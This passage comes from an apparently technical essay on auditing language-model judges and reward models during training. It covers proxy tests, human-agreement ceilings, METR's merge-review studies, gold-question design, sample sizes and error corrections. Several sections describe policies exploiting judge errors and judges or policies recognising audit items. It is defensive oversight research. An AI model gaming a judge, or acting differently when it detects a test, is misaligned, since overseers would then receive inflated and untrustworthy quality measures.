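| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, RB2 version | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, RB2 version | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 62.3% |

The models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than 9 on the everyday pairs. This is partly because the everyday pairs leave less room for differences, since guessing scores 50% on them but only 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses.

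The rankings on the two tests agree more than the narrow range suggests, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two columns. But this comes mainly from the three Skywork V2 models, which lead on both tests. Among the other four, the model with the lowest RewardBench 2 score did best on everyday preferences. RewardBench 2 scores were therefore useful for identifying the strong Skywork family, but not for choosing among the other models.

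The low scores on everyday requests partly reflect differences in users' preferences, not just bad judging. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. Some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity, and a judge with no information about the user can't predict which. If people with good judgment would match these users' choices only 70% of the time, a score of 68.7% would be excellent.

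### Which human ceiling to use

The same doubt applies to any study that treats human opinion as the correct answer. Researchers usually deal with it by measuring how well people agree with each other and taking that as the highest score a judge could achieve.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, defend language-model judges by treating agreement between human raters as a ceiling. For emotional support conversations, they put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. When they test whether judges from different families rank models alike, the average of their five judges reaches about 0.84, which they describe as at or above the human ceiling. They conclude that consistency can justify trusting judges without a human standard to match.

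Their argument has some merit, because human ratings that barely agree with each other are a poor standard. But the 0.84 measures agreement among judges, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other on criteria where they disagreed with people. When Huang and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of real support conversations, the correlation was only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure better suited to data with many tied ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their consistency tests don't replace a study in which people apply the same rubric.

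Studies that compare judges directly with people provide better support for judges. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether responses contained a particular violation. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 between a judge and a person and 0.76 between two people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 to 0.84 between judges and the combined labels of five experts. This was within the range for pairs of experts on all three qualities it measured. Both studies asked fairly specific questions, which may be why people agreed with each other so well.

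Combining several people's labels gives the judge an advantage that a single person doesn't have. An average of several ratings is less noisy than one rating, so anything that tracks the raters' shared opinion correlates with it more strongly. If a judge's correlation with one rater is $r_1$, and any two raters correlate at $\rho$, the judge's correlation with the mean of $n$ raters is

$$r_n = r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

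provided the raters vary equally. On task quality in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, $r_1$ is 0.418 and $\rho$ is 0.474. With three raters, the formula gives 0.519, the figure they report. The judges now seem to beat the human ceiling of 0.474, although they haven't improved.

A fair comparison measures the judge and the human rater against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues leave out one rater and compare both that rater and the judge with the mean of the other two. On task quality, the correlations are about 0.55 for the rater and 0.49 for the judge, so the judge again does worse. The expert study above compares combined labels with pairs of experts, so it may overstate how well its judges do, though each expert also agreed with the judges individually at 0.66 to 0.88.

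A judge can seem to agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does and still often mislabel responses on which both experts agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses a judge to classify how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The judge chooses one of four labels for what happened to the model's original claim. Corrected agreement on these labels was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. But on responses where both experts chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. The figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four labels to whether the model kept or dropped its claim. The 0.52 and 0.54 come from samples of different sizes (320 and 100 responses), which may account for some of the discrepancy.

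The right ceiling depends on the decision. Someone replacing a single annotator with a judge should check that the judge agrees with the same independent raters at least as well as that annotator does. A developer using the judge as a reward also needs to know how often it is wrong when people clearly agree, because a policy can exploit those errors. If agreement is low even among people, matching it may mean very little. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither people nor models labelled evaluative language consistently enough to supply training data, and recommended checking models separately for each new task.

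### When code is right but the proxy falls short

When people disagree about taste, it is hard to tell whether the judge is bad or the proxy is. Programming avoids this problem because tests can show whether software works without using a judge, and experienced developers can then say whether they would use it.

In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared an agent's test results with human reviews of its code. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, it passed all the tests written for the original human solutions. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

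Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence of how often passing code is unusable. The faults are more informative. Three of the four passing solutions had the main functionality right, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These faults were about as common in solutions that failed the tests. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution. The researchers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

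In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes approved gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about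 models' code as about human code, but without it the gap is wider, at about 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke existing code or didn't solve the problem. Better test scores also didn't always mean more usable code. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but maintainers approved hardly any more of Opus 4's changes. Most of the improvement was in code that passed the tests but that maintainers rejected for its quality.

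Failing the tests was much better evidence than passing them. Maintainers reviewed failing changes on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work.

The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt, without the feedback a human developer would get. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The study shows that a judge could agree with the tests every time and still approve a lot of code that maintainers would reject.

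### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

Developers care about judges mainly because of the policies trained with them. If training with a more accurate judge reliably produced a better policy, a developer could test whether accuracy transfers to open-ended tasks by training a policy with each judge and asking people which policy they prefer.

Zhang and colleagues experimented with ratings and got better policies but less accurate verdicts with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They also tried a weaker judge and changed the judge's instructions in two other ways.

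| Change to the judge | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | Better in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Same change, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Better in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Verdict before the explanation | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | Best or tied for best in 12 of 16 comparisons |
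| All rubric items in one request | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 comparisons |

Accuracy and policy quality moved in opposite directions for both judges with ratings, but mostly moved together with the other two changes. Many of the differences between policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the policies had fewer than two billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies and was also on the three-model panel that decided which verdicts were correct, so a bias in that model could affect both measures.

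Benchmark rankings are also only loosely related to training results. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared ways of choosing which of two responses a policy should learn from. One method had a judge score each response against a checklist made for the prompt, with help from code where possible. The others used reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM, which ranked fourth and 24th on RewardBench in July 2025. Both did better on RewardBench than the checklist method.

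| Source of the training signal | IFEval: prompts with every constraint met | InFoBench: requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Checklists | 72.6% | 84.1% |

On these tests, the best policy came from the method with the lowest RewardBench score, and the fourth-ranked reward model did worse than the 24th. But on AlpacaEval's general requests, Skywork's policy beat the checklist policy by a wide margin. Which judge is better can depend on the kind of work, and IFEval in particular may suit a method that uses code to check constraints.

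In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations from 16,038 human preferences and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. For each checkable prompt, one model wrote 32 responses. The researchers used these responses instead of planting errors because they wanted mistakes like those that arise in training. They then trained policies with several reward models and had users of Chatbot Arena, a public site, compare the policies' responses. Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, another benchmark, were associated with worse policies after training.

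Their results on checkable prompts show that a judge's accuracy on one subject is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. With one set of instructions, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response on 86% of mathematics pairs but only 54% of programming pairs. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in their main comparison, leaving out a baseline that judges only by length, the correlation between mathematics and programming accuracy is about 0.1. If a judge's accuracy on mathematics barely predicts its accuracy on programming, there is little reason to expect it to predict accuracy on essays much better.

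A test closer to the intended task can predict results better. In tests by Frick and colleagues, Skywork, the fourth-ranked model on RewardBench, picked the response that met IFEval's constraints only 54% of the time, compared with 58% for ArmoRM. The policy trained with ArmoRM later also scored higher on IFEval than the one trained with Skywork. A comparison of two models is very weak evidence, but the IFEval test would have been a better guide here than the RewardBench ranking.

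Malik and colleagues found that how well a benchmark score predicts performance also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. RewardBench 2 scores correlated well with performance when the reward model selected the best of several finished responses. When the researchers used reward models to train policies with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, low scores were a rough sign of poor results. But reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. A low proxy score can therefore be a reason to reject a judge, but proxy scores may not help a developer choose between two decent ones.

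### From a correlation across judges to one training run

An auditor usually wants to know how far to trust one judge, while a correlation across judges describes a group. Jia, Song and colleagues found a high correlation, 0.82, between reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 and on everyday preferences, but with only seven models it is almost no help in predicting how another will score. A straight line fitted to their results predicts that a new model scoring 75% on RewardBench 2 will score about 65% on everyday preferences, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 59% to 71%, which is wider than the whole range of scores they observed.

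More models would narrow the interval, but the correlation would still come from comparing different judges at one time. It may not apply when an auditor repeats a proxy test on the same judge during training.

Suppose three judges have these accuracies at the start of training, and a developer chooses Judge C:

| | Accuracy on proxies | Accuracy on essays |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, start | 80% | 65% |
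| Judge B, start | 85% | 70% |
| Judge C, start | 90% | 75% |
| Judge C, after 500 steps | 92% | 60% |

At the start, proxy accuracy and essay accuracy are perfectly correlated across judges, and each extra point on proxies goes with an extra point on essays. That pattern predicts 77% on essays for Judge C after 500 steps. Its actual accuracy is 60%, because the policy has learned to write polished essays with weak arguments, and the proxies don't include any essays like that.

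The first three rows are consistent with this. More capable judges tend to be better at both checking word limits and assessing arguments, so the two accuracies rise together across judges. During a training run, the judge's ability stays the same while the policy's responses change. Differences in ability then no longer link the two accuracies, so there is no reason to expect them to keep moving together.

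Ludwick and Hsiao found a rank correlation of 0.85 between judges' results on planted errors and on errors that people had labelled. This supports using planted errors to choose a judge, but not treating a stable catch rate as evidence that the chosen judge is still accurate on the policy's latest essays. Establishing that link would take both expert verdicts on open-ended responses and proxy results from several checkpoints in each of several runs, because proxy accuracy and open-ended accuracy could fall together by coincidence in a single run.

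## Running the audit and estimating the judge's error

To learn whether proxy results track a judge's accuracy on open-ended work, an auditor has to measure both during training. The records that training already produces are not enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that prompts, responses and rewards look the same whether every accepted response is right or some are wrong, because right and wrong responses get the same reward once accepted. A program that raised an alarm from those records alone would raise it just as often when nothing was wrong. The proof makes no assumptions about what a correct response looks like, so an auditor can still reasonably suspect, for example, a policy whose answers have shrunk to 18 words, but confirming the suspicion requires a verdict from outside the training loop.

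### One round of the audit

1. List the judgments that the judge makes in training and choose proxies that resemble them. Constraints supply many results cheaply, but a judge of long reports also needs planted contradictions and some loosely worded rubric items that experts settle.
2. Save the current policy and have it answer the audit prompts, since its habits change during training. For planted errors, damage the responses it has just written.
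3. Mix these responses with ordinary ones, without labels, and keep the known results from both the judge and the policy.
4. Leave the audit responses out of the policy's update.
5. Record false positives and false negatives separately for each type of proxy and each checkpoint.
6. Replace some of the items before the next round.

The fifth step matters because an average over all proxies can hide a change in one type. Here are some possible false-positive rates, each measured on 400 failing responses:

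| | Constraints | Rubric items | Planted errors | All proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 5.0% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 10.7% |
| Step 500 | 5.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

The overall rise of 2.5 points could be due to chance, but the rise on rubric items is very unlikely to be, so the developer knows to investigate those items.

If the judge's error rate rises after the auditor replaces old items with new ones, the judge may be doing worse on the policy's latest responses, or the new items may be harder. The auditor can distinguish the two by having the saved starting policy answer the new items as well. If the judge's error rate on those answers is still 5%, the new items are no harder than the old ones.

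### Test items that the judge or policy can recognise

Companies that pay online workers to label data have long checked their work with "gold" questions, whose answers the company already knows. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that gold questions are normally mixed with regular ones so that workers can't detect them. If workers cooperate to identify the gold questions and answer those more carefully, the questions no longer measure the quality of their ordinary work.

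Gold questions are especially easy to spot when the set is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which workers flagged gold questions that kept coming back. One remedy is programmatic gold, where a program generates new questions with known answers, much as a constraint template takes new values. Even that may not be enough, because Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser add-on that detects gold questions despite such measures. They found that workers who used it spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the rest.

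In the last result, nobody's ordinary work got worse, but the extra care workers took on gold questions would still make them look more accurate than they were on everything else.

A language-model judge usually scores each response in a separate conversation, so it can't share lists of test items with other judges. It could still treat proxies differently from ordinary prompts because of their form. When a prompt requires exactly five numbers, the judge may check details that it would ignore in a response to a request for advice. The form can also change how the policy answers, so that the judge scores responses unlike those to ordinary prompts.

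An auditor can look for such differences by training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to tell proxies from ordinary tasks:

1. Collect 1,000 proxies and 1,000 ordinary tasks, each with the policy's response.
2. Train the classifier on half of each group.
3. Test it on the other half, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The two halves should not share templates or source documents, or the classifier could succeed by memorising them. An accuracy close to 50% means this classifier found no usable difference, though a better one might. An accuracy of 95% means the proxies are easy to recognise, and the auditor should find out which features reveal them. If the classifier relies on phrases such as "at most 150 words", the auditor can take proxies from real requests that already contain a limit. If it relies on the style of the model that planted the errors, the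 auditor can remove that clue by having the same model make harmless edits to other responses.

A difference that a classifier can detect may not affect the judge. The auditor can test this by giving the judge the same items with and without the telltale feature. If the judge misses 5% of the planted errors when the prompt looks like a test and 12% when it looks like an ordinary request, 12% is the better estimate of its miss rate during training.

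Proxies can look like ordinary tasks and still differ from them in difficulty. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing gold questions whose correct answers are highly certain. This is fair to workers whose pay depends on the result, but in a judge audit it favours easy items. Keeping only the items on which experts agree has the same effect.

### How many items a checkpoint needs

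Small audits can miss large changes. To detect a rise in an error rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

items at each of the two checkpoints, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

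For a rise from 5% to 10%, the result is 435 responses. For false positives, all 435 must truly fail, so the auditor has to collect more than 435 in total.

| Rise in false-positive rate | Failing responses needed | Total if 40% fail | Total if 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 15% | 141 | 353 | 1,410 |
| From 5% to 10% | 435 | 1,088 | 4,350 |
| From 5% to 7% | 2,213 | 5,533 | 22,130 |

These numbers apply to each type of proxy separately. They are too low if several items come from one response, since errors cluster within a response. With $m$ items per response and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the auditor should multiply $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$. For three items per response and a correlation of 0.2, that raises $n$ from 435 to 609.

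An auditor who compares 20 later checkpoints with the first will also get about one false alarm on average, even if the judge's error rate never changes. Repeating the round with new items before stopping a training run is an easy precaution.

The number of gold questions needed to detect a rise in the judge's error depends on the size of the rise, and hardly at all on how many verdicts the judge gives in training. Crowdsourcing has a simpler rule, but it comes from research on estimating workers' quality rather than detecting changes in it. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, which suggests that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For a judge that gives 100,000 verdicts, that would be about 316.

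### What the audit implies about all of training

Even a perfectly measured error rate applies only to the verdicts that the auditor can check. Let $c$ be the coverage, here the share of the judge's training verdicts that have an independent result, and let $e$ be the error rate on those. If $u$ is the unknown error rate on the rest, the overall error rate is

$$E = ce + (1-c)u$$

Without further assumptions, $u$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so

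$$ce \le E \le ce + 1 - c$$

| Coverage | Audited error rate | Lowest possible overall rate | Highest possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 44.8% |

The two limits are always $1-c$ apart, whatever the audited error rate. Even if the judge made no mistakes on the covered 30%, the range would run from 0% to 70%. To narrow the range, the auditor has to raise the coverage or learn something about $u$.

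Auditors can easily exaggerate coverage by counting prompts instead of judgments. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prompts have a word limit, and the judge assesses ten aspects of every response. Code can check only 600 of the judge's 10,000 judgments, so coverage is 6%, not 60%. If the audited error rate is 8%, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.5% and 94.5%.

A judge that gives one overall score is even harder to cover. The number of words in a response doesn't determine its correct score, so strictly speaking none of the scores has a known result. Specially built items, such as a report with two figures swapped, don't add to coverage because they aren't part of the judge's work in training. They can help estimate $u$, but only if accuracy on them transfers to that work.

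A decent judge is very unlikely to be wrong about every unchecked verdict, so a developer might assume that $u$ is at most 30%. This lowers the upper limit in the first row from 71.5% to 22.5%. Most of that 22.5% comes from the assumption, so the developer should state the assumption alongside the result.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

An auditor who knows the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates can estimate how many responses truly pass. The method comes from epidemiology, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing responses that the judge passes, or one minus the false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of truly failing responses that the judge rejects, or one minus the false-positive rate.

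If a share $\pi$ of responses truly pass, the judge's pass rate $J$ is made up of the correct passes and the wrongful ones:

$$J = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{J + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a judge passes 70% of responses and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the estimated true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%.

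Those two error rates come from proxies, so the correction is only as good as their match to the judge's error rates on open-ended work. If the specificity on that work is really 0.60, the same 70% pass rate implies that only 54.5% of responses truly pass. If it is 0.30, none do, because the judge would pass 70% of responses even if every one of them truly failed.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same algebra to each reward. With a false-positive rate of $\rho_0$ and a false-negative rate of $\rho_1$, they replace the noisy reward $\tilde{R}$ with

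$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

In the example, an accepted response gets 1.07 instead of 1, and a rejected one gets −0.27 instead of 0. Averaging these values over all responses gives the corrected pass rate, 0.667.

However, the formula can't identify which of the accepted responses were wrong. It also wouldn't change training under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives 1.07 and −0.27 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues noticed this and use the corrected values after that step instead.

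They also assume that the error rates do not depend on the content of the response, an assumption that applies equally to the pass rate. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4o and other models accepted wrong answers 35% to 66.8% of the time when the answers began with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. If the policy learns to open that way, the specificity falls while the auditor's formula still contains the old figure, so the estimate of true passes rises when it should fall.

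### Weighting proxies to resemble the training tasks

An audit's mix of items usually reflects which proxies are easy to build. Reweighting adjusts for this by counting each kind of task in proportion to its share of training. If $P_g$ is the share of training tasks of kind $g$ and $e_g$ is the judge's error rate on proxies of that kind, the estimate is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_g P_g e_g$$

| Kind of task | Audit items | Judge's errors | Share of training |
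|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual requests | 300 | 12 (4%) | 30% |
| Advice | 80 | 8 (10%) | 40% |
| Long reports | 20 | 5 (25%) | 30% |

The judge is wrong on 25 of the 400 items, or 6.3%, but its error rate is 12.7% when the items are reweighted to match the training mix. More than half of that 12.7% comes from 20 long reports, and the judge's true error rate on long reports could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from 100 items that already matched the training mix. It would have been better to build more long reports.

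The classifier used to detect recognisable items can also supply weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of proxies and ordinary tasks, and it gives a proxy a probability $q$ of being an ordinary task, the proxy's weight is $q/(1-q)$. A proxy that it can't distinguish from ordinary tasks ($q = 0.5$) gets a weight of 1, while one with $q = 0.1$ gets 0.11. But if the classifier identifies every proxy with near certainty, almost all the weights are close to zero and a few unusual proxies largely determine the result.

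Reweighting can't estimate the judge's error on a kind of task that has no proxies. If the audit includes no fiction, there is no error rate to multiply by fiction's share of training. Reweighting also can't correct for proxies that are easier than the ordinary tasks in the same category. In an experiment by Hettiachchi and colleagues, crowd workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, and their accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Gold photographs with one or two faces each would have overstated the workers' accuracy on crowded photographs, even after weighting by subject or location. An advice prompt with a word limit could mislead in the same way, because it belongs to the right category but tests the judge on counting.

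### Labelling a small sample of ordinary work

The most direct way to learn about $u$ is to have experts judge a random sample of the open-ended responses that no checker covers. The sample can be fairly small. Imagine that the judge has passed 70% of 10,000 such responses, and experts label 200 of them without seeing its verdicts:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 36 | 144 |
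| Judge fails | 5 | 51 | 56 |
| Total | 113 | 87 | 200 |

The judge's false-positive rate here is 36 out of 87, or 41%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the rate measured on proxies had been 20%, this sample would be strong evidence that it doesn't transfer to open-ended tasks. Two hundred labels are enough to detect a discrepancy of this size, but not a small one.

The sample also improves the estimate of how many responses truly pass. A method called prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a model. It starts from the judge's pass rate on all $N$ responses and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the $n$ labelled ones:

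$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(J_j - H_j)$$

$J$ is 1 if the judge passes a response and $H$ is 1 if the experts do. The judge passed 72% of the sample and the experts passed 56.5%, so the judge overstated the pass rate by 15.5 points. The estimate is therefore 70% − 15.5 points, or 54.5%. The experts' labels alone would have given 56.5%, which is slightly too high because the sample happened to contain a larger share of responses that the judge passes.

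Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 66.7%, this estimate doesn't use error rates from proxies, so it doesn't depend on transfer. Its margin of error is 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the experts' labels alone. This modest gain is equivalent to about 65 extra labels, and a more accurate judge would increase it. With a very poor judge, this basic version can be less precise than using the experts' labels alone.

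The 200 labels do far more for the bound. The judge was wrong on 41 of them, which puts $u$ at 20.5%. With 30% coverage and an audited error rate of 5%, the overall rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.205 = 0.159$$

The overall error rate is probably between 12% and 20%, allowing for chance in the expert sample. Without the sample, we would know only that it was between 1.5% and 71.5%.

All of this assumes that the experts' labels are correct. Where competent people would accept either verdict, the auditor should count the responses separately, not as judge errors. The result also applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. A reasonable plan is therefore to run proxies at every checkpoint and pay for expert labels at the start, at the end, and whenever the proxies or a cheaper signal suggest a change. Over several runs, the checkpoints with both measurements would also show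 whether the two error rates rise and fall together.

### Choosing the cases for people to review

A random sample spends much of the experts' time on verdicts that are obviously right. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, instead direct people to the verdicts that are most in doubt. Their system handles a judge's choices between two responses and works in rounds:

1. It starts with a small set of the judge's choices that people have checked.
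2. A model learns from these to estimate, for every other choice, the probability that a person would agree with the judge.
3. The system adjusts each estimate using similar choices, especially ones it already trusts.
4. People review some of the choices that remain uncertain, and their answers go into the next round.

The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Zhang, Hung and colleagues designed the system this way because an audit that starts with a fixed set of supposedly reliable examples can inherit the biases of the judge or rule that selected them.

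Reviewing only the verdicts that look doubtful is a good way to find and correct mistakes, but those verdicts don't represent the judge's work as a whole. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and is wrong on 5% of the 800 that look safe and 40% of the 200 that look doubtful. Its overall error rate is 12%, but an auditor who reviews only the doubtful verdicts will measure 40%.

The auditor can undo this distortion by reviewing some safe verdicts too and recording the chance that each verdict had of being chosen:

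| | Verdicts | Reviewed | Errors found | Multiply by | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look safe | 800 | 40 (1 in 20) | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Look doubtful | 200 | 100 (1 in 2) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 42 | | 120 |

The raw error rate among the reviewed verdicts is 30%, but the estimated total of 120 errors gives the correct rate of 12%. Cai and colleagues use the same calculation when they send a random fraction of rejected answers to a second model and scale up the number it accepts. They treat every answer their mathematics checker accepts as correct, which is reasonable because the checker is strict. With a language-model judge, the auditor also has to sample accepted responses, since those contain the false positives.

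The calculation fails if some verdicts have no chance of review. The risk is serious during training, when the policy learns to write responses that the judge accepts, perhaps with great confidence. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether their verdicts were right. An auditor who reviewed only verdicts the judge was unsure about could miss the errors that the policy was exploiting.

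### Training the judge on checkable tasks

Known results can also improve the judge. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, an open model that acted as its own judge on subjective tasks. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained the model as a judge on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to each general prompt and ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Meanwhile, the developers kept updating the judge with the model's latest responses to tasks with verifiable results.

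Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website states that the purpose is to keep the judge accurate on the latest policy. This addresses a real weakness of fixed judges, whose errors can grow as the policy changes. The technical report also describes the process as transfer learning, in which gains on verifiable tasks improve judgment on tasks with no explicit reward signal. This is plausible, but the report's account of the method doesn't test it, since it gives no figures for the judge's accuracy on those tasks. Training on mathematics could teach a judge to check each step of an argument, or it could improve only the judge's mathematics.

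Once developers have trained a judge on a set of items, its results on those items no longer show how well it judges others. The judge may have memorised the items or learned a rule that works only for items of that kind. For example, training on code-checked word limits might reduce the judge's error rate on word limits from 12% to 3% without changing its error rate on essays.

Crowdsourcing has the same conflict between teaching and testing. In the face-labelling experiment, Hettiachchi and colleagues tried several ways to improve quality, including higher pay for harder images and dividing up the work. The only one of the five basic approaches that helped was "visible gold", in which workers answer gold questions and then learn how they did. The best version raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold. They also note earlier evidence that such feedback can bias workers towards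 the chosen examples. A company that has taught workers with visible gold needs separate, hidden questions to measure their ordinary work.

The auditor should set audit items aside before the judge's training begins. These should include whole constraint templates and source documents, not just individual prompts, because a new word limit barely tests a judge that has trained on thousands of others.

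Xu and colleagues separate the two uses in a system that regularly retrains a judge on human-verified verdicts. In a private auditing task at Amazon, they trained the first judge on about 65,000 past cases and updated it with four later batches. They set aside 2,634 earlier cases to test whether the judge got worse on old material, and 894 later cases to test whether it could handle new material.

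Their public tests show that the benefits of retraining can be uneven. They updated judges with human preferences from Chatbot Arena and compared them with judges trained in two more common ways. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the updated judge's accuracy was 70.2% on difficult instruction-following questions, versus 57.1% for the better alternative, and 62.1% on questions with objectively correct answers, versus 60.5%. The researchers also report that the judges got worse at the safety questions in RewardBench 2. An auditor who had held out only instruction-following items would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline on safety.

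Another option is to repair the judge before training and then leave it unchanged. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that tests a reward on counterexamples, checks each repair against all the cases collected so far, and freezes the reward while it is in use. The collected cases show whether a repair has brought back an old mistake, but an independent audit needs different cases, because these guided the repairs.

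Freezing also makes audit results easier to interpret. If the judge and the policy both change between checkpoints, a new error rate could come from either. An auditor can separate the causes by saving both and testing every combination on the same held-out prompts. The results might look like this:

| | Responses from the start | Responses from step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from the start | 5% wrong | 14% wrong |
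| Judge from step 500 | 4% wrong | 8% wrong |

Retraining helped here, since the updated judge makes fewer errors on the late responses than the original would have made. But the error rate in training still rose from 5% to 8%, because the policy changed faster than the judge improved.
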